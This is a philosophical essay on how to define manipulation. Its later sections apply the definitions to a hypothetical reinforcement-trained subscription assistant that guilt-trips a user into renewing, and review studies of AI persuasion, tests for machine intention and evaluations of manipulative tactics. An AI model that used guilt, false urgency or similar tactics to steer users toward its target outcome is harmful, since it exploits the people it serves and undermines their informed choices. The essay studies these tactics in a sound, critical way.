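Klenk's account doesn't require us to uncover a hidden plan, because it depends on something the manipulator fails to care about. In Klenk's version, C acts manipulatively towards P if and only if:

- C aims for P to do, think or feel something by means of some method; and
- C disregards whether that method reveals to P whatever reasons P has to do, think or feel it.

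A method reveals reasons if it makes P more likely to act on her reasons because she recognises them. It need not be an argument, since a picture or a show of emotion can also help someone see what matters. C's disregard need not be conscious. *Interpersonal Manipulation* compares the manipulator to what Harry Frankfurt calls a bullshitter. Unlike a liar, who wants you to believe something false, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true.

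Klenk agrees with Baron that manipulators need not want their targets to reason badly. Klenk's account also allows for manipulators like Frank, who is so anxious to have Ellen at home that he never asks himself why she agrees. Klenk says the account allows for "unintentional or at least unconscious manipulation", but only "unconscious" really fits, because the first condition still requires the manipulator to have an aim.

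On this account, the drinks company manipulates Nina, the thirsty cinemagoer, with its hidden image of lemonade. The company wants her to buy the drink and would have used the image whether or not the image helped her see a reason to buy it. It doesn't matter whether the marketing director sincerely believes in lemonade or has never thought about Nina's reasoning, or whether the company wanted to keep the image secret or only to avoid spoiling the film. The account improves on the definitions that made the answer depend on these facts.

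The company's poster of a swimmer probably also counts as manipulation, because the company chose it for the same reason. Klenk accepts that visible advertising can manipulate people. In one of his examples, Zaire, an expert in online marketing, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why they appear and tries to ignore them, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

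On this account, a history teacher manipulates her class if she makes them memorise the textbook because she wants them to believe what it says and doesn't care whether they see why. If she only wants to fill the hour, she isn't manipulating them, because she isn't trying to make them believe anything. In either case, the pupils may learn the same sentences and be equally unable to defend them.

The substitute who gives Grace's astronomy lesson purely for the fee is another awkward case. His demonstration with a ball and lamp shows the students the reasons for the explanation, but he doesn't care whether it does. If he wants them to accept the explanation, he counts as a manipulator under both Klenk's conditions and Gorin's.

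### Does indifference cover too much?

*Interpersonal Manipulation* also offers a test for whether C cares about revealing reasons. C passes if C would have chosen a different method had this one not revealed P's reasons.

Taken literally, the test implies that James did not manipulate his cousin Jacques when he gave him powerful arguments against God's existence so that Jacques would kill himself. If the arguments hadn't given Jacques what he saw as a reason to die, they wouldn't have worked, and James would have tried something else. Klenk clearly doesn't want this result, because he says that manipulators sometimes show people reasons, but never as an end in itself. The test should therefore be whether C would still have used the method if it had worked just as well without revealing any reasons. James would have, but a good teacher would not.

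However, the robber who threatened Valerie would also still have used his method. He would gladly have used a magic word that made her hand over her money for no reason. So he is a manipulator by the improved test, although he is usually given as an example of coercion, not manipulation.

Klenk gives two answers about coercion. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he accepts that manipulation may include some coercion, which would add elements such as force. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he says that coercers differ from manipulators because they care a great deal about reasons, since a threat works only by giving the victim a good reason to comply. But James cared about Jacques's reasons in exactly this way, so it is hard to see how Klenk could use this difference to count James as a manipulator but not the robber.

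The account also covers a lot of innocent behaviour. A man who wears cologne on a date wants his companion to feel attracted to him, and probably doesn't care whether the smell reveals any reason for it. Parents often use whatever works to get a small child to put her shoes on. Klenk accepts that parents and lovers manipulate, and adds that this is often perfectly all right. He doesn't use "manipulation" as a term of criticism. For him, whether manipulation is wrong depends on whether the situation calls for giving reasons. Parents owe more reasons to a fifteen-year-old than to a two-year-old, so the same tactic becomes less acceptable as the child grows up.

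This reply is consistent, but it leaves largely unanswered the original question of why the hidden image seems objectionable and the cologne doesn't. Klenk's definition puts both in the same category, so explaining the difference requires a separate theory of when people owe each other reasons.

Jongepier and Klenk admit that the account may stray too far from how people ordinarily talk about manipulation. They also ask whether manipulation might occur only where the influencer has a duty of care. That requirement would exclude the man with the cologne and include the history teacher, who owes her pupils more than sentences to recite. But it wouldn't settle the dispute over advertising, because Arrington's critics and defenders disagree about how much a company owes its customers.

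### Weather, accidents and blame

If manipulation required no intentions at all, a snowstorm that kept Tonya at home could manipulate her, and so could a song on the radio that made Nina think of swimming. People say such things only figuratively. There would also be nobody to blame, which is a problem if calling something manipulation is a way of holding someone responsible for it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to argue against the claim that a cafeteria manager can't be manipulating anyone because he has to put something at eye level. Jones is travelling to a job interview on a crowded underground train, along with a rival for the same job. The passengers can't help bumping into one another, but Jones deliberately bumps his rival out of the door just as it closes. Jones isn't excused just because someone was bound to bump the rival.

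The rival misses his interview whether Jones or the crowd pushes him, but he can complain that somebody deliberately made him miss it only if Jones pushed him.

This is a good argument against the view that manipulators need no intentions. It is much weaker against Baron and Klenk, because both require an aim and a snowstorm has none. Someone who thinks Frank has a hidden motive can also explain how he differs from a snowstorm.

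Blame doesn't require a deliberate wrong either. We blame a driver who never had his brakes checked, though less than one who ran somebody over on purpose. Ellen can blame Frank for never noticing what his remarks did to her, and she would be angrier if she found out he had planned them.

Someone who thinks manipulation requires no intentions could reply that blame isn't all that matters. If we care mainly about Ellen, we want to know whether she made up her own mind, and the answer might be the same whether her guilt came from Frank's scheming or from a sad film about fathers. Casement defended unintentional indoctrination in much the same way. But it would be clearer to say that the film harmed Ellen's judgment than that it manipulated her.

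### When a storm has the same effect

Philosophers of free will have studied whether C's intentions matter to P, mostly with more extreme examples. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) begins with two killers invented by Alfred Mele. Chuck enjoys killing, and freely made himself that way by stifling his doubts when he was younger. Sally was one of the kindest people on earth until last night, when a team of psychologists replaced her values with Chuck's while she slept. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, finds that this fits her new values, and kills him that afternoon.

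Many people think Chuck is responsible for the killing he committed and Sally isn't responsible for hers. On "manipulator-focused" views, this is because Sally was subject to another agent's will. On "bypassing" views, it is because her new values bypassed her capacity to assess and control what she cares about, and it doesn't matter who or what caused this.

We can test the two explanations by replacing the psychologists with a natural force. Natalie is as kind as Sally was, until an electromagnetic storm over her house changes her brain in the same way and she kills her neighbour too. If Natalie is no more responsible than Sally, then the psychologists' intentions don't explain why Sally isn't responsible. On bypassing views, neither woman is responsible. Manipulator-focused views can't explain why Natalie isn't responsible, and their supporters often accept that she is.

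The best case for manipulator-focused views comes from another of Mele's examples. A goddess called Diana knows the laws of nature and the exact state of a universe in which earlier events determine everything. She creates a fertilised egg that will grow into a man called Ernie because she wants him to perform a certain act thirty years later and knows that he will. Bernie has the same life and performs the same act, but nobody planned it. Many people think Ernie is less responsible than Bernie. Nothing bypassed Ernie's judgment, since he never had other values for Diana to override, so her purpose seems to make the difference.

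Several manipulator-focused views resemble parts of Arrington's account. Robyn Repko Waller holds that an agent deserves less blame for an act if another person effectively intends it and brings it about by intervening, unless the agent got that person to intend it. This is close to Arrington's first two conditions and has the same problem with ordinary influence. Suppose Carl has been cranky, so a friend suggests that he eat a chocolate bar, and he does. On Waller's view, Carl is less to blame for eating it than if he had thought of it himself. She can say that the difference is tiny, but De Marco and Cyr reply that her conditions can't explain why the difference is so much larger for Ernie.

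Waller's view also makes Sally's excuse depend too much on what the psychologists intended. Suppose another neighbour, Henry, sees Sally getting rid of George's body, so she kills him as well. The psychologists neither intended nor foresaw this. But if Sally isn't responsible for killing George, it would be strange to hold her fully responsible for killing Henry just because the psychologists didn't plan his death.

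Gideon Yaffe emphasises the manipulator's persistence. His manipulator keeps track of how P responds to reasons and would put P back on course if P strayed, so fewer lives are open to P than if bad luck had influenced P in the same way. This persistence resembles the open-ended resolve in the any-contingency reading of Arrington's third condition. De Marco and Cyr object that if the psychologists died as soon as they finished with Sally, she would seem no freer.

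They also mention Frankfurt's example of a neuroscientist who stands ready to make a man choose a certain way but never has to, because the man chooses that way himself. The man still seems responsible. This supports the earlier objection to the any-contingency reading, that a back-up plan that C never uses makes no difference to P.

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias look for the cause that most reliably predicts the act across different circumstances. In Ernie's case this is Diana's decision, because she would have foreseen any distraction and allowed for it. This fits Arrington's idea that a controller guarantees the result. But De Marco and Cyr imagine a novice brain surgeon who, by luck, turns a kind woman into a killer at his first attempt and fails with every later patient. The woman seems no more responsible than Sally, even though the surgeon did not guarantee the result.

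One of their pairs of cases isolates the manipulator's intention especially well. Mac is driving to his next target with a machine that can rewrite people's values. His truck hits a rumble strip, and a coffee cup falls on the button just as the machine is pointing at Claudia, who is asleep on a passing bus. She goes home and kills her neighbour. In one version Mac's target was someone else, and in the other he was on his way to do exactly this to Claudia. It is very hard to believe that she is responsible in the first version but not in the second.

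Deery and Nahmias cite experiments by Murray and Lombrozo (2017) as evidence that people excuse the target more when there is a manipulator. In one story, somebody drugs a businessman so that he desperately wants to kill, and he does. In the comparison story, a nut falls into his coffee, and he kills the person in front of him because he would rather do that than be scalded. De Marco and Cyr point out that the drug also changes the man far more than the nut does, which could explain why people excuse him.

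They don't think manipulator-focused views are hopeless, since every view they discuss has some implausible results, and bypassing views still can't explain Ernie's case. But ordinary manipulation is more like Sally's case than Ernie's. Irving and the drinks company try to change people who already have their own values and habits, and neither designed anyone from birth.

Mele gives a much milder example that resembles Nina's case. Carl has promised himself to give up snacks for six months. About once a day, someone flashes a subliminal message that gives him an urge to eat a snack. He can resist the urge and usually does. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for giving in depends on whether the urge came from the message or arose in the normal way.

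We can run the same test on Nina. Suppose an editor's mistake leaves a single frame of an old lemonade advertisement in the film, and it affects her exactly as the company's image did. She is just as unable to notice or question the link. If the company's image made her choice less her own, so did the mistake. The difference is that the company's intention gives her a reason to resent the company, just as Jones's rival can resent Jones but not the crowd.

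## How would the conditions apply to a persuasive AI system?

Owen pays £80 a year for an app that teaches Italian. He hasn't opened it since March, so he goes to cancel. A chat assistant tells him, truthfully, that Marta, the learner he used to practise with, has asked twice when he is coming back. Owen feels guilty and renews, although he can see that the message is meant to keep him subscribed.

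A developer made the assistant by training a language model, a program that generates text, with reinforcement learning. The model wrote to thousands of departing customers, and whenever one renewed, the training procedure made the model more likely to write similar messages. Nobody told the model to mention practice partners. The company that owns the app then bought the assistant and put it on the cancellation page.

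In Arrington's terms, P is Owen and A is the renewal. But C could be the developer, the company or the assistant itself.

### The people behind the assistant

The description "whoever opens the cancellation page" applies to Owen before he decides anything, even though the company has never heard of him, just as "the next person at the machine" applied to the robber's victim. Suppose the company expects 60% of such customers to renew. If people can intend a result they have only a fair chance of bringing about, the company intends Owen to renew and meets the first condition.

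Whether the developer meets this condition depends on what it sells. If it built the assistant to keep subscribers from cancelling, and takes a share of each renewal, it has much the same intention as the company. But it may have no intention about renewals if it sells a general model that its clients adapt for anything from homework to sales.

The company's intention was also effective, as the second condition requires, because it led the company to install the assistant, which wrote the message that led Owen to renew. But the renewal must also come about in roughly the way the company foresaw, so that flukes don't count. If the company expected the assistant to offer discounts and describe new lessons, it has some excuse, because it never planned to make anyone feel guilty.

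The excuse fails if the company asked for whatever works, because guilt is then one of the methods it was prepared to use, as hunger was for the captor. It also fails once the company has read a few hundred transcripts and left the assistant running, because it then foresees the messages about Marta. If the company deliberately avoids reading the transcripts, it is a good example of Klenk's indifferent manipulator.

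The three readings of the third condition again lead to different answers. On the strict reading, the company doesn't control Owen, because it didn't give him his conscience or his bank card. On the remaining-conditions reading, the company does control him, because the app already had his card details and he lacked only a wish to stay, which the company installed the assistant to supply. On the any-contingency reading, the company doesn't control him, because it allows a discount of at most 30% and would let him go if he had lost his job.

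The assistant itself is harder to judge. It can move from discounts to flattery to guilt for as long as Owen stays in the chat, with almost no money or effort from anyone. This is closer than a car commercial to the open-ended resolve in the any-contingency reading, although the assistant can only write messages and can't, for example, pay Owen's rent.

Back-up plans are also hard to check in a human controller but fairly easy to check in software. We usually have to take a person's word for what he would have done if his first plan had failed. But an engineer can copy the assistant, run it on a thousand imaginary versions of Owen, including one who feels no guilt and one who has no money, and read what it writes to each of them.

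| Condition | Developer | Company | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| C intends Owen to renew | Holds if it built the assistant for renewals, fails if it sells a general model | Holds | Depends on what machine intention is |
| C's intention is effective | Holds if it intended renewals and was ready for any method | Holds if it was ready for any method or knew of the guilt messages | The message was effective, but an intention may not have been |
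| Third condition, strict | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Third condition, remaining-conditions | Holds if it intended renewals | Holds | Depends on what machine intention is |
| Third condition, any-contingency | Fails | Fails | Fails, though it comes close within the chat |

### A formal definition of machine intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a definition of intention that could fill the gaps in the last column. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would remove its reason for acting as it does. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would still want to start the fire if her car were certain to burn anyway, so he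 doesn't intend to destroy it.

To make this exact, they use a structural causal influence model, which is a diagram of a decision with equations attached. The diagram contains the agent's decision, the events that may follow, and a utility, which is a number measuring how well things turn out for the agent. The equations describe how each of these depends on the others. Background facts that the agent doesn't choose, such as the type of customer, have probabilities. A setting is one complete combination of these facts, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action based on what the agent can observe.

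Suppose the agent follows policy π. It intentionally causes an outcome O in a particular setting if there is an alternative policy π′, a set of outcomes Y that includes O, and a set of settings W that includes this one, such that

$$E_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; E_{\pi'}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi}\mid W}\Big]$$

The left side is the agent's expected total utility from π. The right side is what it could expect from π′ if, in the settings W, the outcomes Y turned out as they would have under π. Y and W must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set of outcomes or settings would satisfy the inequality.

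Suppose the assistant writes to a hundred customers like Owen, and each renewal is worth 1 to it and each cancellation 0. Forty of them would renew whatever it wrote, twenty would renew only if it made them feel guilty, and forty would leave regardless. Under π the assistant sends the guilt message and sixty renew, so its expected utility is 0.6 per customer. Under π′ it sends a plain summary of the account and only the first forty renew, so its expected utility is 0.4.

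If the twenty persuadable customers were guaranteed to renew, as they would have done under π, the plain summary would yield 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is as good as the guilt message. So the assistant intentionally causes those twenty renewals, but not the other forty, which didn't need to be guaranteed for the summary to do as well. Ward and colleagues treat a video recommender the same way. If a viewer sometimes falls asleep with the app running, the recommender doesn't intend the viewing time it gains while he sleeps.

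The definition also counts means as intended. If the twenty renew because they feel guilty, the assistant intends their guilt too, because the plain summary would be just as profitable if that guilt were guaranteed. If the message also spoils Owen's appetite, that is a side effect, because guaranteeing it wouldn't make the plain summary any more profitable.

Ward and colleagues' definition of intention gives a clear meaning to Arrington's first condition and most of the second. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision was an actual cause of that outcome, at least according to the agent's own picture of the world. Their definition has no counterpart to Arrington's third condition, but this may not matter much.

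### Can anyone test for it?

The definition is hard to apply because it refers to "the agent's own picture of the world". The model must therefore represent the agent's beliefs, and nobody can simply look up what the assistant believes about Owen. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. An observer changes the situation so that the outcome is already guaranteed, and sees whether the agent behaves differently. If it does, it intended the outcome. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that would choose the best policy after any such change and never switches policy without gaining by it.

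They tried this test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They instructed it to get a user to say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user mentioned a banana first, it agreed that it was a great choice and stopped hinting. When the user suggested an apple, it kept steering him towards a tropical fruit. So by this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple".

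Another trial shows that the test can easily mislead. A user asked for an English translation of some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and GPT-4 translated them. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken at face value, this means that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest other explanations. The added sentence may have alerted the model to what the instructions were, or it may have led the model to prioritize being harmless over being helpful. These are a handful of conversations with an old model, so they illustrate the method but are weak evidence about today's systems.

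The same test would work on Owen's assistant. A tester could tell it at the start that Owen has already renewed and only wants to change his password. If the messages about Marta stop, that is evidence the assistant was using them to get a renewal. If they continue, training may only have given it a habit of mentioning practice partners.

The test is still needed even though the developer trained the assistant to get renewals, because the assistant may not intend to get them. In one experiment that Ward and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a program to collect a coin in a simple video game, where the coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the program, it carried on to the right, so it had never intended to get the coin. An assistant rewarded for renewals might similarly have learned to prolong conversations, if long conversations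 usually ended in renewals.

A more basic objection is that the behavioural test attributes intentions to too many systems. A thermostat switches off the heating when the room is already warm, so by this test it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems, and say that intention is a more suitable description the better a system fits the model of a rational agent. That is sensible, but it makes machine intention a matter of degree, and Arrington's first condition requires a yes-or-no answer.

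### Four axes of AI manipulation

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) use a looser test, under which a system has intent if we can understand it as "engaging in a reasoning or planning process for how the behaviour impacts some objective". The test is meant to separate systematic manipulation from accidents, such as a guilt-inducing message that a half-trained system produces at random. They stress that they make no claim about machine minds and that designers remain responsible for what their systems do.

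Ward and colleagues' trials include an example that fits this test well. They told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first. If Owen's assistant wrote itself a note that guilt about Marta might stop him from cancelling, most people would call that planning. But many systems write no such notes, and Carroll and colleagues admit there is no consensus on what it takes to understand a system as reasoning or planning.

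Intent is only one of the four axes along which they think definitions of AI manipulation vary. All four apply to the assistant:

- **Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward during training. The assistant plainly has one. But an incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, and the behaviour doesn't require an incentive, since a language model can also pick up guilt trips by imitating the novels and arguments in its training data.
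- **Intent.** The assistant may have learned to act on its incentive systematically, or it may have sent the message about Marta by chance.
- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Owen knows that the message is there to keep him. He may not know that it is the survivor of thousands of experiments on people like him.
- **Harm.** Owen has lost £80 on lessons he won't take, unless the guilt gets him studying again.

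Carroll and colleagues think that covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They say that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if he accepts it and coerced if he doesn't. But an open guilt trip fits neither category. Janice's father didn't coerce her into cancelling her holiday, and the assistant didn't coerce Owen, who could have closed the window.

Leturc and Bonnet (2020), in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, formally define manipulation as deliberately using another agent as an instrument while making sure that the victim doesn't know. Like Ward and colleagues, they exclude side effects. But they also assume that whoever does something deliberately knows that he is doing it, which rules out unwitting manipulators such as Ellen's father, Frank. Their definition also doesn't help decide whether the assistant manipulates, because someone would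 first have to establish what the assistant knows.

### How persuasive are these systems?

The conditions matter here because chat systems can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders, involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded the work.

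In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The AI systems shifted opinion by 8.2 points more than members of the public did, and by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000.

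Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching and practised against the AI system that had beaten them, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI systems normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems lost their advantage over the coached debaters.

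The fourth experiment is closer to Owen's case because it involved money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a professional fundraiser from a firm that used to collect for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI system raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

The effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI system nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This fading is somewhat reassuring about political persuasion but less so about subscriptions, because the company needs Owen to feel guilty only until he presses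 the button.

These experiments measure effect, so they bear on Arrington's second condition. They don't bear on the first, because Hackenburg and colleagues supplied the goal themselves by instructing the systems to persuade. A £1 bonus is also very different from £80 of someone's own money, and the participants had signed up for paid surveys.

In the policy experiments, the researchers told the systems to persuade by giving information, which sounds like rational persuasion. The average number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved. But accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's sense that the system had made things up was nearly unrelated to how much of what it said was wrong. Giving people many claims, when false claims work about as well as true ones, may be one of Gorin's means that don't reliably track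 reasons, even though all the claims appear to be reasons.

### Counting manipulative messages

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) look more directly at the means of influence. They work at Google DeepMind and tested the company's model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investment and health supplements.

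Participants gave an initial opinion and then either talked to the model or, in the control group, read a set of one-sided cards. The model had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to favour a riskier fund. In one condition the researchers told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. Afterwards the participants could make a commitment, such as staking part of a bonus on their chosen fund.

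Akbulut and colleagues had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the replies when the persuading model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when that model had only the goal. The second figure matters more for Owen's developer, because a system given only a target may appeal to guilt even if its developer never mentioned guilt.

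Yet in most comparisons, the model changed people's minds or behaviour about as much without instructions to manipulate as with them. The model was slightly less likely to succeed in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, but this is only a correlation. It may have appealed to guilt when a conversation was already going badly. The health task came closest to selling a subscription, because participants could give up part of their bonus for a trial of a supplement. The researchers found no significant difference between the model and the cards in how many people paid for the trial. Participants found the model duller and more repetitive on health than on the other topics, so this may be a weak test of what a well-trained sales assistant could do.

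This evaluation measures means and effect separately, which is better than measuring effect alone, but it doesn't measure intention. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberately bypassing someone's capacity to reason, but they identify it by checking whether a message contains one of the eight tactics. They also found more tactics when they replaced the human participants with simulated ones, so tests on simulated users may overestimate how often an assistant uses these tactics with real people.

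Akbulut and colleagues describe DarkBench, a 2025 test that checks a model's replies for manipulative design patterns, including tactics for retaining users. It measures the means a model uses, without a human target. DeceptionBench, also from 2025, examines the reasoning that models write before they answer. It comes closest to Carroll and colleagues' test of intent, though the written reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer.

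### Objective or effect in the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones, "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person" or group. The ban applies only if the distortion appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

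For Arrington, nobody controls Owen unless somebody intends him to renew, but the word "or" in the Act means that a distorting effect can be enough. The European Commission explains how it interprets the ban in its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, adopted on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* points out. AI Law Decoded's *Prohibited AI Practices Under the EU AI Act* quotes them as applying the ban even if the distortion occurs "without the intent of the provider or deployer", who in Owen's case are roughly the developer and the company.

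The wording of the Act seems to require intent for manipulative techniques, though not for subliminal ones, whereas AI Law Decoded concludes that the ban doesn't require intent. The phrase "objective or effect" describes the distortion, but "purposefully" describes the technique. The company could therefore say that it never chose to make anyone feel guilty.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, commented on a draft that already contained the word "purposefully". They proposed to look for the purpose in the AI system itself, using Carroll and colleagues' axes of incentives, intent and covertness. For intent, they borrowed a test from Hal Ashton. A system aims at an outcome if it could have acted otherwise, can recognise the outcome when it happens, predicts that its action will lead to it, and benefits from the result. On this approach, the company couldn't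 defend itself by pleading ignorance, but a regulator would have to show what the assistant predicted, and nobody knows how to determine that.

Franklin and colleagues also want a broad definition of "subliminal", which they take from Bermúdez and colleagues. It would cover any technique whose target is likely to be unaware of the attempt, how it works, or its effect on his decisions. The manipulative branch of the ban would then matter less, because an assistant that exploits people's loneliness without their noticing could count as subliminal even though they read every word. But the definition would stretch the term to cover most of what Packard complained about in 1957.

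In Owen's case, the harm condition is harder to meet than the purpose condition. *Prohibited practices*, published by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists the conditions of the ban as cumulative, so the ban doesn't apply to the assistant if any one of them is not met. An unwanted £80 renewal is unlikely to count as significant harm to Owen. The Act also mentions harm to a group, so a regulator might argue that a million such renewals together amount to significant harm, but the assistant would have to be far more successful than the evidence on supplements suggests.

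Other areas of law are just as divided about intention. Carroll and colleagues report that manipulating a financial market is illegal in the United States only if it is intentional, whereas British law doesn't require intent. Most American law on deceptive trading doesn't require intent either, though courts still treat proof of it as important evidence.

Europe's broadcasting rules are much simpler. The Audiovisual Observatory notes that Article 9 of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive prohibits commercial communications that use subliminal techniques. The rule bans the technique itself, so if the drinks company put its hidden picture of lemonade into a television commercial, a regulator would only have to find the picture. The regulator wouldn't have to show that Nina bought a drink, that the picture harmed her, or that anyone had thought about her ability to reason. Hidden pictures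 hardly seem to work, so the rule probably prevents few purchases, but it doesn't burden honest advertisers either.

It would be hard to write a similar rule for Owen's assistant, because its messages have to be judged in context. A regulator can recognise a hidden picture without knowing anything about the viewer. But the sentence "Marta has asked twice when you are coming back" is a guilt trip on a cancellation page, while Owen might have been glad to read it in April.
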